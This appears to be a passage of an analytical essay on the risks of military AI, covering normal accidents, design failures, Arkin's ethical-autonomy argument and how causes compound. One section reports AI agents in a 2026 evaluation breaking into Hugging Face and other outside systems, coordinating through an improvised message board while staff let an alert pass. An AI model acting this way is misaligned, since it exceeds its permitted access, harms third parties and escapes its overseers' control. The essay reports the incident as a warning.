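In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow blamed some disasters on the structure of the technology instead of anyone's choices. In his terms, a system is complex if its parts affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled if a failure spreads before people have time to step in. Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent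 in the system, even if they are rare. Adding safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complex and can create new kinds of accident.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the standard example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so the water could not get through. A repair tag covered the light that would have shown the valve was closed. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its warning light failed. All of this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open relief valve.

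Scharre finds the same pattern in the Patriot shootdown of the American F/A-18. Interference, possibly from other radars nearby, produced a false ballistic missile track. An operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for the missile, unaware or forgetting that the battery was in automatic mode, and the battery fired at once. Army investigators could not explain why the Patriot interceptor hit the F/A-18.

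Even a very unlikely failure becomes probable if there are enough opportunities for it. The coalition had 60 Patriot batteries in that war and flew 41,000 sorties, so a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose the chance of a wrongful shot is one in a million each time, and there are two million independent encounters. The chance of at least one wrongful shot is

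1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,000,000 ≈ 0.86,

or about 86 percent. Human operators did at least stop the batteries after each shootdown. Scharre warns that identical autonomous weapons could all have the same fault and keep firing on friendly forces until someone regained control or they ran out of ammunition.

High-reliability theorists are more optimistic. They studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists practices they recommend, including keeping backup channels, training constantly, learning from near-misses, and giving authority to the people closest to a danger. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that people and AI must together meet this standard in high-risk uses.

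Perrow thought that military and industrial systems often face an impossible choice, because their complexity requires people on the spot to make decisions while their tight coupling requires control from the centre. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), high-reliability theorists reply that front-line staff can decide for themselves if everyone shares the same commitment to safety.

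The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He concluded that the near-accidents, including several during the Cuban Missile Crisis, are evidence against high-reliability theory. In his view, individual common sense did more to prevent war than any organisation's ability to stop mistakes.

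A Soviet false alarm in 1983 shows how much can depend on one person. A satellite warning system reported five American missiles, and the rules required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov's decision fits Sagan's argument, but high-reliability theorists could also cite it as support, since they want people close to a danger to use their judgement.

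It is hard to tell which theory is right, because a long safe record may be luck, and after an accident anyone can say that the organisation was never truly reliable. People also disagree about which accidents were normal. Scharre includes the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, but according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow blamed that disaster and the Chernobyl meltdown on serious failures by managers. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

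Normal-accident theory explains unintended escalation and air-defence accidents fairly well, because machines act within seconds in those cases, but it explains Minab poorly, because the wrong database entry went uncorrected for years.

### Mistakes that begin with the design

Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories start too late, because many decisions that affect safety are made years before anyone uses the software. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The longer the software ran, the less precisely it tracked missiles. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The failure was foreseeable, and more disciplined soldiers would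 not have prevented it.

The Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had a related problem. Its combat system gave the aircraft's altitude correctly but did not show whether it was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times. They reported that the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, had argued in the 1970s for a display that showed the change in altitude. The Pentagon's 153-page investigation never mentions the company that developed the system.

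Ding blames a method called the waterfall model, in which developers fix the requirements first and hear from users only near the end, when changes are expensive. For contrast, he describes the Kabul evacuation of 2021, in which developers in constant contact with users repaired an overloaded flight-planning program within 12 hours. His cases suggest that institutions can cause accidents by consulting users too late as well as by cutting tests short, though all the cases are American, and scheduling flights is very different from choosing targets.

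This partly supports Hegseth's demand for early feedback from operators, but Ding is sceptical of the Pentagon's enthusiasm for faster software development, which it often justifies by efficiency rather than safety. Civilians in a wrongly targeted building can't give feedback the way soldiers can about a confusing screen.

### What accuracy would leave unsolved

Some of military AI's problems will probably disappear as the technology matures. Vision models can learn to recognise tanks in snow, for example, although an enemy will keep looking for new ways to fool them. But some of the ethical risks would remain even if the software never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

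The dignity objection applies even to weapons that make no mistakes. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a web page by campaigners, argues that algorithms cannot understand the value of a human life and so should never decide who dies.

Accuracy could also make war more tempting, because a government that expects to kill few civilians has less reason to avoid a fight. If better weapons halved the number of civilians killed in an average war, twice as many wars would leave total civilian deaths unchanged, and three times as many would raise them by half. Nobody knows whether wars would become more frequent, but the possibility is a reason for caution. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, add that AI increases the moral distance between those who use force and those who suffer it.

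A government could also use accurate weapons for unlawful ends. Facial recognition currently makes more mistakes with women and people of colour. Better software would remove that unfairness, but it would also make it easier to hunt down members of a minority. The campaigners point out that one person could launch a swarm of autonomous weapons. A ruler with such a swarm could carry out a massacre with very few people's obedience, instead of relying on thousands of soldiers, some of whom might refuse.

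Greater ability also doesn't ensure that an AI system will stay within its instructions. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI (2026) says this happened during one of its own model evaluations, so neither the agents nor the setting was military. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also got into other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

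A weaker system could not have broken in. The agents' skill made their behaviour more dangerous without making them more obedient. One incident cannot show whether more capable models disobey more often, but an army should not assume that a more capable autonomous weapon will keep to its assigned area.

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). People also had a chance to intervene. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an improvised message board that the agents were using to move through the network, but decided not to stop the evaluation.

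### Could machines behave better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that AI could make war less cruel. He expects autonomous weapons to break the law of war less often than soldiers do, though not to be perfect. A machine has no fear or anger and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. He restated the argument in IEEE Spectrum in 2015, in *Autonomous robotic weapons could reduce civilian casualties*, writing that machines can "truly assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant".

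Much of his evidence concerns human failings. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, about 10 percent admitted hitting or kicking civilians or damaging property unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

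These figures show plenty of room for improvement, but not that machines would do better. Arkin wrote, around 2010, that it was "too early to tell" whether his project would succeed. He listed several unsolved problems, including how a machine could distinguish combatants from civilians.

His point about self-preservation is persuasive. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had their own lives to protect, whereas an uncrewed battery could have waited and risked only equipment. But the army would still have to program it to wait, and might not do so if the radar was expensive or troops were nearby.

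The absence of emotion is a weaker argument. Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge and recklessness but also punishing a population, gaining a strategic advantage and killing people who might fight later. He says such thinking is alien to AI, but governments can still think this way, and a machine without anger also lacks the pity that might lead it to refuse. Arkin would build legal limits into the software, but a government that wanted to kill civilians could remove them. His proposal is therefore much more promising for an army that already wants to obey the law.

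Replacing people with machines may also leave the cause of an error in place. Arkin suggests that machines would avoid the human tendency to fit new information to existing beliefs, which he thinks contributed to the Vincennes disaster. Ding reports that later studies put more of the blame on information overload and awkward displays. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also warns that AI may reduce human error while introducing new kinds of mistakes.

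To show that Arkin is right, researchers would need to compare missions in which people chose the targets with similar missions in which machines did. Independent investigators would have to count the civilian dead in the same way for both, ideally without knowing whether a person or a machine had chosen the target. If people made wrongful strikes 4 percent of the time and machines 2 percent, the researchers would need about 1,140 investigated strikes in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would also have to check whether using machines led the army to strike more often.

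Arkin offers no such comparison. In the 2024 figures for Maven, human analysts identified objects correctly more often than the software did, but those figures cover labeling objects, not deciding to fire. The war with Iran involved more than enough strikes for a large study, but officials have published the number of targets without the number of mistakes.

Arkin suggests that machines could watch for violations and report them, which would not require an autonomous weapon. Many troops said they would not report a comrade, so an unarmed system that recorded what happened could be useful, provided that someone outside the unit saw the recordings.

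### How the causes act on one another

The causes do more harm together than separately. Fear of a rival gives an army a reason to shorten its tests, and shorter tests leave more faults undiscovered. If the model is opaque, its users are less likely to notice those faults. The officials responsible for investigating the resulting mistakes may gain more by not doing so. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites research suggesting that an organisation's ability to judge risks and field reliable systems depends at least as much on its bureaucracy as on its technology.

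An invented example shows how the effects multiply. Suppose a new targeting model has ten serious faults, and there are three chances to catch each one:

- Full testing finds 80 percent of the faults, but rushed testing finds only 50 percent.
- Users catch 60 percent of the remaining faults if they can see the model's reasons, and 20 percent if they cannot.
- An army that investigates its strikes corrects 50 percent of what is then left, while one that discourages investigation corrects 10 percent.

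With rushed testing, an opaque model and no encouragement to investigate, 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 3.6 faults remain. Full testing alone would reduce this to about 1.4, a readable model alone to 1.8, and better investigation alone to 2. All three together would leave 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each remedy helps without the others, but none alone leaves nearly as few faults as all three together.

After the events in the example, unrecorded faults make the software look reliable, which makes it easier to justify a shorter test next time. A rival that sees the new system in service may then hurry too. This sequence can also begin without a rival. A funding deadline contributed to the skipped Osprey tests, and the plan for a huge opening attack left little time to check the targets in Iran.

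The table removes one cause at a time and assumes that the others stay as they are.

| Cause removed | What would probably improve | Risks that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between states | Less pressure to cut tests and human checks | Haste from deadlines and war plans; high limits on civilian deaths; use against a state's own people |
| Opacity | Reviewers and investigators could see why a model chose a target | Wrong data; reviewers without time or authority to act; accidents between fast systems |
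| Immature technology | Far fewer mistaken identifications | Outdated target records; easier decisions to go to war; accurate persecution |
| Institutional haste | Armies would find more faults before use | Deception by an enemy; failures that no test reveals; harm that leaders accept |
| Leaders' tolerance of civilian harm | Fewer strikes that planners expect to kill many civilians | Mistaken identity; unintended escalation; faults hidden from leaders |
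| Tight coupling | More time for people to stop a false alarm | Slow errors like the one in Minab; deliberate attacks on civilians |

The dignity objection applies in every row, because it holds as long as a machine decides whom to kill. The other risks would be somewhat less separate in practice. For example, without competition between states, ministries would probably feel less need to hurry.
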